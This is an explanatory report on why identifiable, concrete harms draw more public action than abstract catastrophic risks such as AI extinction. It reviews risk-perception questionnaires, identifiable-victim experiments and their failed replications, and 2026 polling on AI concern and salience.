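# Why concrete small harms mobilize publics more than abstract catastrophe, and what follows for AI

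## What counts as a concrete harm and what counts as mobilization

A single death can lead to a law, while a warning that humanity could die out often leads to little more than a few days of news. In July 1994 a neighbor previously convicted of child molestation murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in New Jersey. Less than two years later, the House of Representatives passed Megan's Law by a unanimous voice vote and President Clinton signed it. The law requires police across the United States to make information about registered sex offenders public. In 2005 a Florida law named after another murdered girl went from introduction to signature in a month. By contrast, in the autumn of 2026 leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence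 is developing too fast* (2026). President Trump pushed back, citing competition with China, and a public debate followed.

These cases are hand-picked. Most deaths lead to no law, and governments sometimes act on a warning. How far the pattern holds depends on how one defines "small", "large", "concrete" and "mobilization".

### Risk and expected harm

In everyday speech, a risk is any bad thing that might happen. Specialists use the word more narrowly, and in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) lists the unwanted event, its cause and its probability among the common meanings. For comparing a small harm with a large one, the useful meaning is probability multiplied by severity. If severity is measured in deaths, the product is the expected number of deaths. Risk analysts adopted this usage after the Reactor Safety Study, an influential 1975 American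 report on nuclear accidents, and it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

To illustrate the multiplication, suppose one hazard kills exactly 200 people every year and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing everyone alive, about 8 billion people.

- Certain hazard: 1 × 200 = 200 expected deaths a year
- Unlikely hazard: 1/10,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 expected deaths a year

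By this measure the unlikely hazard is 4,000 times as bad. Its probability would have to fall below 1 in 40 million a year for the certain hazard to be worse. But anyone judging from experience would conclude the opposite, because over an 80-year lifetime the certain hazard kills 16,000 people with names and relatives, while the unlikely one has a more than 99% chance of killing nobody.

The unlikely hazard in the example is a catastrophic risk, meaning a possible event that would kill or disempower very large numbers of people. It is also an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Counting expected deaths misses part of what is at stake in an existential risk because it leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

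The figure of 800,000 does not settle which hazard deserves more effort. It leaves out what each would cost to reduce, and several philosophers have criticized the technical definitions of risk as too limited. The figure also depends on a probability. In professional risk analysis, according to Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), a probability is supposed to be an objective frequency or propensity, not merely a degree of belief. Engineers can get such a number for a component with a long, well-documented service record. For a new type of component they have expert estimates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as far more uncertain and in need of continuous updating. Any probability of an AI catastrophe is an estimate of this less certain kind. So when someone is unconcerned about the unlikely hazard, an observer can't tell whether they are failing to respond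 to its scale or simply don't believe the 1 in 10,000.

### What makes a harm concrete

In this report, a concrete harm is one that has already happened to particular people and whose cause can be named. Such harms usually have several other features. The table compares Megan Kanka's murder with a general warning that AI could cause human extinction.

| Feature | Murder of Megan Kanka | Warning of extinction from AI |
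|---|---|---|
| Known victim | A seven-year-old girl | Everyone, so nobody in particular |
| Vivid detail | Photographs, a street, a trial | Scenarios that somebody has to imagine |
| Nearness | A neighbor's house | Unknown date and place |
| Already happened | Yes | No |
| Someone to blame | A man with an earlier conviction | Disputed in advance |
| Available remedy | Tell residents about registered offenders | Competing proposals, none tested on the event itself |

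When a family blames a chatbot for a death, the case has most of the features in the middle column, so AI as a subject does not inherently belong in the right-hand column.

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the public will send a flood of coins to a six-year-old girl who needs an operation but will hardly react to news that underfunded hospitals are causing slightly more preventable deaths. Psychologists later named this the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to help a specific person more than unnamed or statistical people. A common example is Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who was trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000 in donations. Jenni and Loewenstein observe in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (1997) that similar resources spent on preventive health care for children could have saved hundreds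 of lives, but that raising money for such care is difficult.

But the McClure case has every feature in the table except, perhaps, a clear culprit, while preventive care has almost none besides a remedy. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show which difference mattered. This is the main problem with reasoning from famous cases. Someone trying to produce a similar response would not know whether to look for an identifiable victim, a deadline or a rescue that can visibly succeed.

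Jenni and Loewenstein separated four differences between identified and statistical victims: how vividly people see them, how certain they are to die without help, whether the dangerous event has already occurred, and what share of the "reference group" can be saved. The reference group is the population the victims are counted among. If 120 people are going to die in plane crashes this year, the reference group is the millions who fly, but once a particular plane has gone down with 120 people on board, it is only those 120.

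One of their tests changed all four at once. Visitors to the Pittsburgh airport imagined running a hospital on a tight budget. Some read that they had refused an expensive experimental treatment for a child already in the hospital with lead poisoning, and that the child died. Others read that they had refused to pay for lead screening in the community, and that a child later died. In both versions, the refused measure had only a 0.1% chance of saving a life. People who read about the hospitalized child said they would feel more responsible, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after an adjustment for each person's tendency to give high or low ratings.

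Most of the differences disappeared when the researchers changed one feature at a time. Readers of a news story about an earthquake victim trapped in a parking garage were about as willing to close a nearby freeway for "a man" as for a 42-year-old teacher and basketball coach with a wife and a small son, and adding a photograph did not make them more willing. Whether a hiker had already reached a poisoned spring or would reach it tomorrow made no significant difference. The exception was the share of the reference group that would be saved. People gave a pedestrian bridge higher priority when the two deaths it would prevent each year were counted out of the four at that intersection than out of the 1,700 on Pennsylvania's roads, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In an earlier questionnaire, 51% had rated a program that saves 25 people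 out of 25 as more important than one that saves 25 out of 50,000, and only 15% had rated it as less important.

Most versions were tested on only 35 to 60 people, so the tests could easily have missed a modest effect of vividness. They also show how hard it is to change only one feature of a story. To test certainty, Jenni and Loewenstein compared yogurt that was sure to kill ten people through contamination with yogurt that would probably kill about ten through an unsuspected allergy. They noticed afterwards that a company is easier to blame for contamination than for an allergy. In another pair of stories, a pesticide either had already poisoned somebody or was about to, and in the second story the harm could be prevented for free by not spraying. Even the result about 25 out of 25 has a rival explanation, since a program that eliminates a danger may seem more effective or more believable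 than one that barely reduces it. Some features also imply others. A victim who is certain to die makes up the whole of his or her own reference group, so no experimenter can write a story that has the certainty without the large share.

*Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) isolates the effect of identity more cleanly. In the experiment, some participants lost money and others could compensate them. People were more willing to do so when the losers had already been determined than when they were about to be, although they learned nothing about the losers in either case. So having a definite victim can make people slightly more willing to help, even without a name or a face, though some of the best-known later experiments on single victims have failed to replicate. Loewenstein and Small's theoretical account of sympathy, which treats it as a process separate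 from deliberation, lists nearness among the things that strengthen it, along with similarity, vividness and newness.

Extinction is hard to place in the reference-group account. It would kill all 8 billion people, the largest possible share, so by this account people should care about it a great deal. Before the event, though, each person faces only the 1-in-10,000 chance from the invented example, spread evenly over the whole population, and Jenni and Loewenstein say concern is weakest for widely spread, low-probability risks. Which description people respond to may depend on how the risk is presented. Jenni and Loewenstein raise this as one objection to letting the effect guide policy, since a reference group is often a matter of framing and an advocate can pick a favorable one for almost any hazard.

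### Concern, salience, mobilization and policy change

"The public cares about this" can mean at least four things.

- **Concern** is what people say when asked how worried they are about a risk.
- **Salience** is how high the issue ranks for them among all the issues competing for their attention.
- **Mobilization** is costly public action on the issue, such as protesting, donating, contacting a legislator or voting on it.
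- **Policy change** is a new law, rule or official decision.

In a hypothetical town below an old dam, most residents tell a pollster that the dam worries them, but nearly all name rent as the town's biggest problem. Four people come to the council meeting about the dam, and the council leaves the inspection budget unchanged. Concern about the dam is high, while its priority, public action and the policy response are all low, and the residents haven't contradicted themselves. Public pressure doesn't determine what the council does either, since it might repair the dam on its engineer's advice without any pressure, or ignore a crowd.

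American opinion on AI in the autumn of 2026 largely fit this pattern on the first two measures. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Respondents sacrifice nothing by saying so on the telephone, so these answers show concern rather than mobilization. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, which asks people to name the country's top problem in their own words, 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living. AI had no category of its own, and the nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, got 1%. On election day in November, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important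 issue and about 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

Senior congressional staff had expected this. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, 93% of them put inflation among the three issues that would matter most to voters in the midterms, and 6% put AI or data centers there. These answers are guesses about voters, but legislators act on such guesses.

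Part of the gap arises because people can say yes to every question about concern, while a salience question makes them choose. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), about eight in ten adults said the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many said it should prioritize protecting workers.

The choice is also harder to interpret than it looks. Wlezien, in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003), points out that "most important problem" mixes up two things, how much a person cares about an issue and how far things are from what the person wants. In its simplest form the model multiplies them:

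*problem score = importance × |what the person wants − what the person has|*

The person then names the issue with the highest score. Suppose someone gives prices an importance of 0.3 and AI 0.2, and the gap between wish and reality is 8 for prices and 5 for AI. Prices score 2.4 and AI scores 1.0, so the person names prices. If inflation eases and the gap for prices shrinks to 3, prices score 0.9 and the person names AI, though neither AI nor its importance to the person has changed. Using American data from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that people mentioned the economy more when economic indicators worsened. Asking about the most important *issue* instead of the most important *problem* does not avoid this difficulty. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (2011), found that the two questions drew strikingly similar answers, and that answers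 about the most important issue mostly reflected how bad things were at the time.

The standard question has a more basic problem when applied to a catastrophe that has not happened, because it is about problems facing the country today. In September 2009, when the economy was still in bad shape, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly gave about 900 Americans one of four wordings (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011). With the traditional wording, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. The environment rose to 7% when the question was about the world instead of the country, and to 14% when it was about the world in the future. When the question was about the most serious problem the world would face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it", 25% named the environment, more than named anything else, and the economy fell to 10%. A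 telephone survey two months later found similar results, with the environment at 2% under the old wording and 21% under the new one.

So the 1% in Gallup's table suggests that Americans did not see AI as the country's most pressing problem at the time, but it is poor evidence that they think AI unimportant. What people see as most pressing may be more useful for predicting what they will do, since a voter has one vote and limited time for meetings. In Yeager and colleagues' telephone survey, 76% also wanted the government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into serious future problems. That is a high level of support for action, but the survey measured only what people said they wanted.

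### What each kind of evidence can show

Questionnaires in which people rate hazards can show which qualities go together with fear, but they measure attitudes, and people can give a high rating without doing anything about the hazard. An experiment can isolate a cause because it randomly assigns people to read different versions of a story, though the stakes are usually small and the stories artificial. Case histories deal with real laws and campaigns, but historians tend to start from the disasters that changed something and leave out the ones that changed nothing. Polls measure concern and salience across a whole country, but changes in wording can shift their results by as much as Yeager and colleagues found. A message test, in which people read different arguments and then give their opinions, can show which argument shifts an answer in the next few minutes, but usually not whether the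 same person will telephone a legislator a month later.

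## Questionnaire studies of which risks people fear

Arguments over nuclear power led psychologists to study how the public judges risk. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, compared the risks and benefits of many activities and found that society accepts higher risks in voluntary activities, such as sailing one's own boat, than in involuntary ones. Starr worked from statistics, but later psychologists asked people directly. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) describes how their approach, the psychometric model, became the accepted account of risk perception. He argues that it explains much less than its supporters thought.

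### From thirty hazards to two factors

The founding study is *How safe is safe enough?* by Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978). Its 76 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and some of their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, smoking, handguns and nuclear power.

1. One group ranked the items by the risk of dying from each. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky got 20. A second group did the same for benefits.
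2. Everyone said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and how many times safer it should be or riskier it could be.
3. Everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon death follows, how well those exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, how far skill can prevent harm, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.
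4. The researchers averaged the ratings over all participants and looked for qualities that rose and fell together from one hazard to the next.

The last step is factor analysis. If people tend to rate new hazards as poorly understood too, the two ratings overlap, and a statistician can combine them into a single score, called a factor. Each quality's "loading" is its correlation with the factor, which runs from −1 to 1. The average of the nine squared loadings is the share of the variation in the ratings that the factor accounts for.

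Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the ratings. Fischhoff and colleagues called them technological risk and severity, but later studies found a clearer pair, now usually called unknown risk and dread risk. A hazard scores high on unknown risk if it is new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm and poorly understood. It scores high on dread risk if people fear it on a gut level, cannot control it, and expect it to be fatal and to kill many at once.

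In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic placed 81 hazards on a map with these two factors as its axes. Reactor accidents scored high on both factors and bicycles scored low. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier the public judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgments followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

### A repetition in 2013

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study online with the same 30 items and analyzed answers that 75 Americans gave in August 2013. The order of the hazards had hardly changed, with rank correlations between the two studies of 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit. Two factors again explained most of the variation, this time 84%.

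The factors themselves had shifted, as their loadings show. A positive loading means that the quality on the left goes with a higher score on the factor.

| Quality | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
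| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The squares of the numbers in the last column add up to about 3.3. Dividing by nine gives 37%, the share of the variation that the dread factor accounted for in 2013, compared with 21% in 1978. In the 1978 column, the original second factor was mostly about whether a mishap would kill. Gut dread belonged about equally to both factors, and control belonged mainly to the first. So the familiar version of dread, which combines fear, catastrophe and lack of control, fits the 2013 data better than the 1978 data that made the theory famous.

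Perceived risk did not consistently predict how much people wanted a risk reduced. In 1978 people wanted larger reductions for the hazards they judged riskier, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 items. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, at 77, yet on average people wanted little or no reduction. Motor vehicles scored 50, and the two groups wanted them to be about five and eight times safer.

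In 2013, hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor, which reflects unfamiliarity, had lower perceived risk, while those that scored higher on dread had higher perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that both studies were too small for a statistical comparison of their factors. The 2013 participants were also more diverse than the League members, which may explain some of the differences between the studies.

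### What averaging hides

Sjöberg's main objection is to the averaging in step four. The model seems to explain 60% or more of the differences in perceived risk when ratings are averaged, but only about 20% when individual people's ratings are used. *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000) also reports the 20% figure. The model may explain only about 15% of the differences in people's demand that a risk be reduced, according to *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* in Times Higher Education.

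A simple model shows how averaging can do this. Suppose each person's rating of a hazard is a value that everyone shares plus a personal deviation. Let *H* be the variation in the shared values from hazard to hazard, *P* the variation in the personal deviations, and *n* the number of people averaged together. If dread perfectly predicts the shared values and nothing else, it explains

*share explained = H / (H + P/n)*

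With *H* = 1 and *P* = 4, dread explains 20% of the variation in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of 76 people raises that share to 95% without changing anyone's opinion, because the personal deviations mostly cancel out.

Averages are a reasonable way to tell which hazards worry the public more. They are much less useful for predicting who will attend a meeting or write to a legislator, since usually only a small minority does those things and averaging hides how those people differ from everyone else. The 20% figure may also be too low, since *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) found that the usual factors explained individuals' judgments better than researchers had thought.

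Sjöberg also doubts that dread causes perceived risk. Someone who already believes that a reactor is likely to explode will dread it, so perceived risk may cause the dread, and a correlation can't show which comes first. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he adds that the many successful replications prove little because nearly all of them used the same misleading method. His own work points to a different quality, whether people see a technology as tampering with nature.

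### Judged causes of death and the availability heuristic

Estimates of how many people die from something can be right or wrong, unlike ratings of dread. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) used such estimates to test the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The heuristic usually works because common events are easier to remember, but it can fail when a rare event is vivid or widely reported.

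In one experiment, 111 students and 77 League members compared 106 pairs of causes of death. Only 20% of the students knew that stroke killed more Americans than all accidents combined, though it killed 85% more. In another experiment, the researchers told students that motor vehicles killed 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate the annual deaths from 40 other causes. The table compares the average estimates of 39 students with the official statistics.

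| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The estimates in the table show two kinds of error, and only one is good evidence for availability. First, people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, which could simply reflect caution about giving extreme numbers. The estimates also depended on the starting figure people were given. A second group, told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes, including 3,691 for homicide.

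The second error remains after adjusting for the first. The students underestimated homicide, but their estimates were still about twice what their general tendency would predict for a cause that common. Their estimates for diabetes were only about a third of what it would predict. The two groups of students made nearly the same errors of this kind, with a correlation of 0.91.

News coverage followed a similar pattern. Over 184 days, the newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported 278 deaths from homicide and none from diabetes. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a study that compared people's estimates of deaths with the number reported in two newspapers on opposite coasts. With actual death rates held constant, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.85. Slovic and his colleagues note that the influence could run in either direction, since editors may print what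 readers already care about. Sjöberg, however, attributes only a minor part of perceived risk to availability.

Availability can either lower or raise people's fear of catastrophes that have never happened. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could occur. They also report that purchases of earthquake insurance rise after a quake and fall as memories fade. This suggests that people would neglect human extinction, which nobody remembers. But people can also imagine an event from a film or an argument. When biologists publicly raised the remote dangers of recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and in much of the debate people forgot that these were hypothetical.

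### Small accidents as signals

Slovic's 1987 article also helps explain why a small accident can cause a large reaction. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families and friends, because the public already knows that trains sometimes crash. An accident at a nuclear plant or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country even if nobody dies, because people take it as evidence that worse accidents are coming. Slovic called this the accident's signal value and found it higher for hazards high on both dread and unknown risk.

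Such a reaction can be reasonable. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a new technology is badly designed. A badly designed version would have a small accident in half of all years, and a sound one in 5% of years. If a small accident happens in the first year, the chance that the design is bad becomes

*(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 53%*

One accident has more than quintupled the probability that the design is bad, and with it the expected harm from any disaster a bad design could cause. A train crash would have changed such estimates much less, because a century of earlier crashes has already shown how dangerous trains are. So someone who reacts more strongly to the small accident than to the larger crash is not necessarily ignoring scale. But people can draw opposite conclusions from the same accident. Slovic and colleagues observed that the 1979 accident at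 Three Mile Island convinced some people that a catastrophic meltdown was possible and others that the safety systems worked.

### Why people can dread a catastrophe and still do little

These studies are hard to reconcile with the claim that people care less about catastrophe than about small concrete harms. By the definitions of the nine qualities, human extinction caused by AI would be about as dreadful as a hazard can be, because it would kill everyone at once and no individual could avoid it through skill. If dread drives fear, people should fear it more than food poisoning.

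Sjöberg's findings strengthen that prediction. He reports that people care most about how severe an accident would be, and little about its probability once that passes a quite low threshold. But a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below that threshold might ignore it, however bad it would be.

Distinguishing concern from salience resolves part of the difficulty, since these questionnaires measure only concern. *What Risks Are People Concerned About* (1991) came closer to measuring salience by asking people to list risks of personal concern in their own words and pick the five that concerned them most. Their lists varied widely. Women and student-age people were more likely to mention the environment, while men and older people were more likely to mention health and safety. Someone could dread extinction when asked about it but never put it on such a list, which would fit the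 high concern and low salience that American polls on AI found in 2026.

A change in attitude does not guarantee mobilization. Slovic and colleagues give the example of seat belts. A fatal accident happened only about once in 3.5 million car trips, so not wearing a belt on any one trip seemed reasonable. But over 50 years and 40,000 trips, the chance of dying was about 1%. People who considered the lifetime figure were more favorable toward seat belts, but the researchers did not know whether those people would wear them.

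According to Slovic and colleagues, a large and persistent movement against nuclear power had delayed new American plants at great cost even before the Three Mile Island accident. So the prospect of a catastrophe can mobilize people before a similar disaster has happened. Many opponents expected a serious reactor accident in their lifetime, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. They also associated nuclear power with nuclear weapons, which had already killed people, and each planned plant gave them a specific place to defend. Questionnaires can't show which of these factors mattered most, and dread alone can't explain why only some feared hazards produce a movement.

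In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman (2019) compares 100 public risks and argues that Americans' priorities mainly reflect moral judgments about which victims deserve more protection. This would help explain why those priorities don't match death tolls. If he is right, correcting people's estimates of those tolls might not change their priorities much.

### Ratings of AI risks

The results of one survey on AI are not what we would expect if dread determined people's concern. In October 2025, 403 Americans read descriptions of 16 possible problems with AI and rated their concern about each from 0 to 4. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking, reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every mental task, ranked 13th, although participants had read that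 it could end all life on earth.

Superintelligence's low rank overstates how much less it concerned people. Most of the concerns below the top three had very similar scores, and the average for superintelligence was still above "somewhat concerned". The order also does not consistently favor concrete harms. AI relationships came 15th even though their description quoted real users grieving for their chatbots, while the largely hypothetical possibility that a few companies or governments could use AI to dominate society came fifth. AI suffering came last by a clear margin, perhaps because many people think it impossible. Doubt that superintelligence will ever exist could have lowered its score as well, but the survey did not measure how likely people thought each problem was.

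Participants rated their general level of concern before and after reading the 16 hazard descriptions, and it did not rise. This counts against the idea that merely discussing a hazard makes it seem riskier, though many participants may already have heard about most of the problems.

People may also judge AI mainly by the failures they can see. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios about an imaginary chatbot, such as asking it for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Participants often knew about failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often did not know about problems in how developers collect and use data. Li and colleagues based the scenarios on publicly reported incidents, so the study provides little evidence about how people judge catastrophes that have never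 occurred.

Slovic and colleagues describe an older experiment which suggests that people don't allow enough for possibilities they aren't shown. Students used a diagram of reasons why a car might not start to estimate how often each was to blame. One group's diagram left out the starter, the ignition and mischief. The share they gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Experienced mechanics did almost as badly.

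In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Sjöberg found a similar gap in a 1999 survey of Swedes about computers and the internet, and suggests that it arose because people believed they could protect themselves. He also reports that when people feel they have little control over a technology, their demand for government action depends more on the risk they see to themselves than to others. If that is true of AI, many people who worry about its effects on society may not feel personally threatened enough to demand action.

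## Experiments on single victims and large numbers

Thomas Schelling, in the 1968 essay that contrasted a six-year-old girl with underfunded hospitals, also suggested why people respond so differently to the two. One person's death evokes anxiety, guilt and awe but, in a line that Small and Loewenstein quote, "most of this awesomeness disappears when we deal with statistical death." A statistical death is one that we can predict without knowing who will die. Schelling offered this as an observation, and psychologists later tested it in experiments, mainly by asking people to give away money. Giving money is closer to mobilization than rating a hazard is, although the sums were usually $10 or less.

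### The experiments that made the effect famous

Small and Loewenstein's finding that people give more to a definite victim rests on two experiments with real money. In the laboratory, 76 students began with $10 each in tokens, which some then lost in a random draw. Those who kept their money could share it with a loser, whom they selected by picking a number. Students gave an average of $3.42 if they picked the number before deciding how much to give, and $2.12 if they picked it just afterwards. About the same share of each group gave nothing, so picking the number early seems to have increased the size of gifts rather than the number of givers.

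In the other experiment, 234 people at the Pittsburgh airport, shopping centers and other public places earned $5 for filling in a survey. They could then donate any of the money toward a house for a needy family. They gave an average of $2.93 when the letter said the charity had already chosen the family from a list, and $2.33 when it said the charity would choose from the same list later. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

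The best-known experiments added a name and a face. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 for an unrelated survey and handed them a letter from the charity Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger, and promised that donations would go to her. Another gave statistics, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. To encourage more analytical thinking in some groups, the researchers taught people about the identifiable victim effect, showed them the statistics together with Rokia's story, or had them do arithmetic first. The table gives the average donation in three of the four experiments.

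| Experiment | What else people read or did | Statistics | Rokia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (121 people) | Nothing | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| 1 | A short lesson about the effect | $1.26 | $1.36 |
| 3 (159 people) | Nothing | $1.14 | $2.38 |
| 3 | Statistics and Rokia together | – | $1.43 |
| 4 (165 people) | Arithmetic questions | $1.54 | $1.19 |
| 4 | Questions about feelings | $1.45 | $2.34 |

In the remaining experiment, all 99 participants received the lesson, and every group gave between $1.00 and $1.43 on average.

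Rokia received more than twice as much as the millions in both plain comparisons. Analytic thinking removed her advantage by lowering gifts to her, without raising gifts to anyone else. Small and colleagues concluded that sympathy drives giving to a single victim and that deliberation can suppress sympathy but does not easily create it. One result from their first experiment fits this conclusion poorly, because people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics.

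In *The identified victim effect* (2005), Kogut and Ritov tested whether names and faces increase giving to a group as well as to one person. About 120 Israeli students read about either one sick child or eight sick children who needed an expensive drug to survive. Only some students saw the children's names, ages and photographs. Students said they would give more when the single child was identified, but identifying the eight made essentially no difference. They also reported the most distress over the single identified child. In Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues' *Compassion Fade* (2014), compassion began to decline with the second child, but describing the children as a unit reversed the decline.

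A famous case outside the laboratory seems to show the same effect. In September 2015 newspapers around the world printed photographs of Aylan Kurdi, a Syrian child lying dead on a Turkish beach. *Iconic photographs and the ebb and flow of empathic response* presents evidence that the picture had more impact than reports of hundreds of thousands of deaths in the war. But the picture also put Syria on front pages everywhere, so the response may have come as much from the sudden publicity as from the focus on a single victim.

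### Failed replications

The two letters in the Rokia experiments differed in more than the number of victims. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that Rokia's letter had a picture, told a story, explained how the money would help and concerned only a child. The other letter listed facts, included adults, and had no picture or explanation of what a donation would do.

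Hart and colleagues removed these differences. They gave 1,085 Americans either Rokia's story or the same story about girls across Kenya, with a child's photograph, a map or no picture. Neither the number of victims nor the picture significantly changed people's feelings or how much of a possible $50 prize they said they would donate. An earlier experiment with 924 people compared one named mother, five named mothers, statistics about millions, and the statistics together with one mother. It also found no difference.

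These experiments are especially relevant to mobilization because they also measured support for government aid and willingness to volunteer. In the one about mothers, volunteering included writing to a member of Congress and joining a march. The number of victims did not affect any of these measures. Hart and colleagues also describe older research in which a story about one poor American produced less support for welfare than statistics about poverty did, possibly because a story about one person leads the audience to blame that person.

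A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. One by Lee and Feeley (2016), which Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) summarize in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, combined 41 effects from 22 experiments. It found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping. For two groups of equal size and a small correlation *r*, a simple formula translates this into money:

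*difference between the groups ≈ 2 × r × standard deviation*

The standard deviation of gifts in the Rokia experiments, a measure of how much they varied from person to person, was about $2. A correlation of 0.05 would therefore mean a difference of about 20 cents, compared with $1.66 in the first experiment.

Small experiments can easily exaggerate an effect of this size. With about 30 people in each group, as in that first experiment, two averages have to differ by roughly a dollar to reach statistical significance. If the true difference is 20 cents, an experiment this small can reach significance only by overestimating it by a factor of about five. If journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high, a problem called publication bias. Majumder and colleagues note that the three largest studies in the meta-analysis found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802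 participants and found a correlation of 0.004.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's data with several statistical models, some of which allow for publication bias, and averaged the results. They estimated a correlation of 0.002, or less than one cent by the formula above. The data were about 15 times as likely if the effect does not exist as if it does. Corrections like this depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished, and the effect could still exist in particular circumstances even if the average is near zero. Lee and Feeley had found it mainly when an appeal for money included a photo of a child who was poor and not to blame. But Hart and colleagues' Kenyan experiment included that combination and found no effect.

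Maier and his colleagues also repeated parts of the Rokia research with hypothetical donations. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, and plausibly at most 0.3%. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only attempt to repeat the 2007 study and marks it as failed.

Kogut and Ritov's finding also failed to replicate. Majumder and colleagues recruited 2,003 Americans online and analyzed answers from 1,835 of them. They used the original photographs, slightly blurred, and asked how much of an imaginary $5 people would give for the drug. The combination of being single and being identified accounted for about 6% of the variation in offers in the original study and none in the replication. In the replication, people offered about $3 on average whether they read about one child or eight, with or without names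 and faces.

### Whether real giving is different

Defenders of the effect can reply that the famous results came from people with cash in their hands, while the failed replications used imaginary money or a prize that participants might never win. People may offer a lot of such money whatever the appeal, because it costs them nothing. In one of Majumder and colleagues' groups, about 36% offered the full $5, which left less room for a better appeal to raise the average. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that distractions at home may also reduce sympathy. The effect may also depend on mood. *Happy to help—if it's not too sad* (Sabato and Kogut, 2021) found in two studies that people in a negative mood gave more to identified victims, while people in a positive mood did not.

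Several results count against this defense. The Kogut and Ritov experiment that failed to replicate also used hypothetical donations, although another in the same article used real money. Hart and colleagues also cite Lesner and Rasmussen's study of mailed fundraising letters, which found that an identifiable victim worked no better than statistics.

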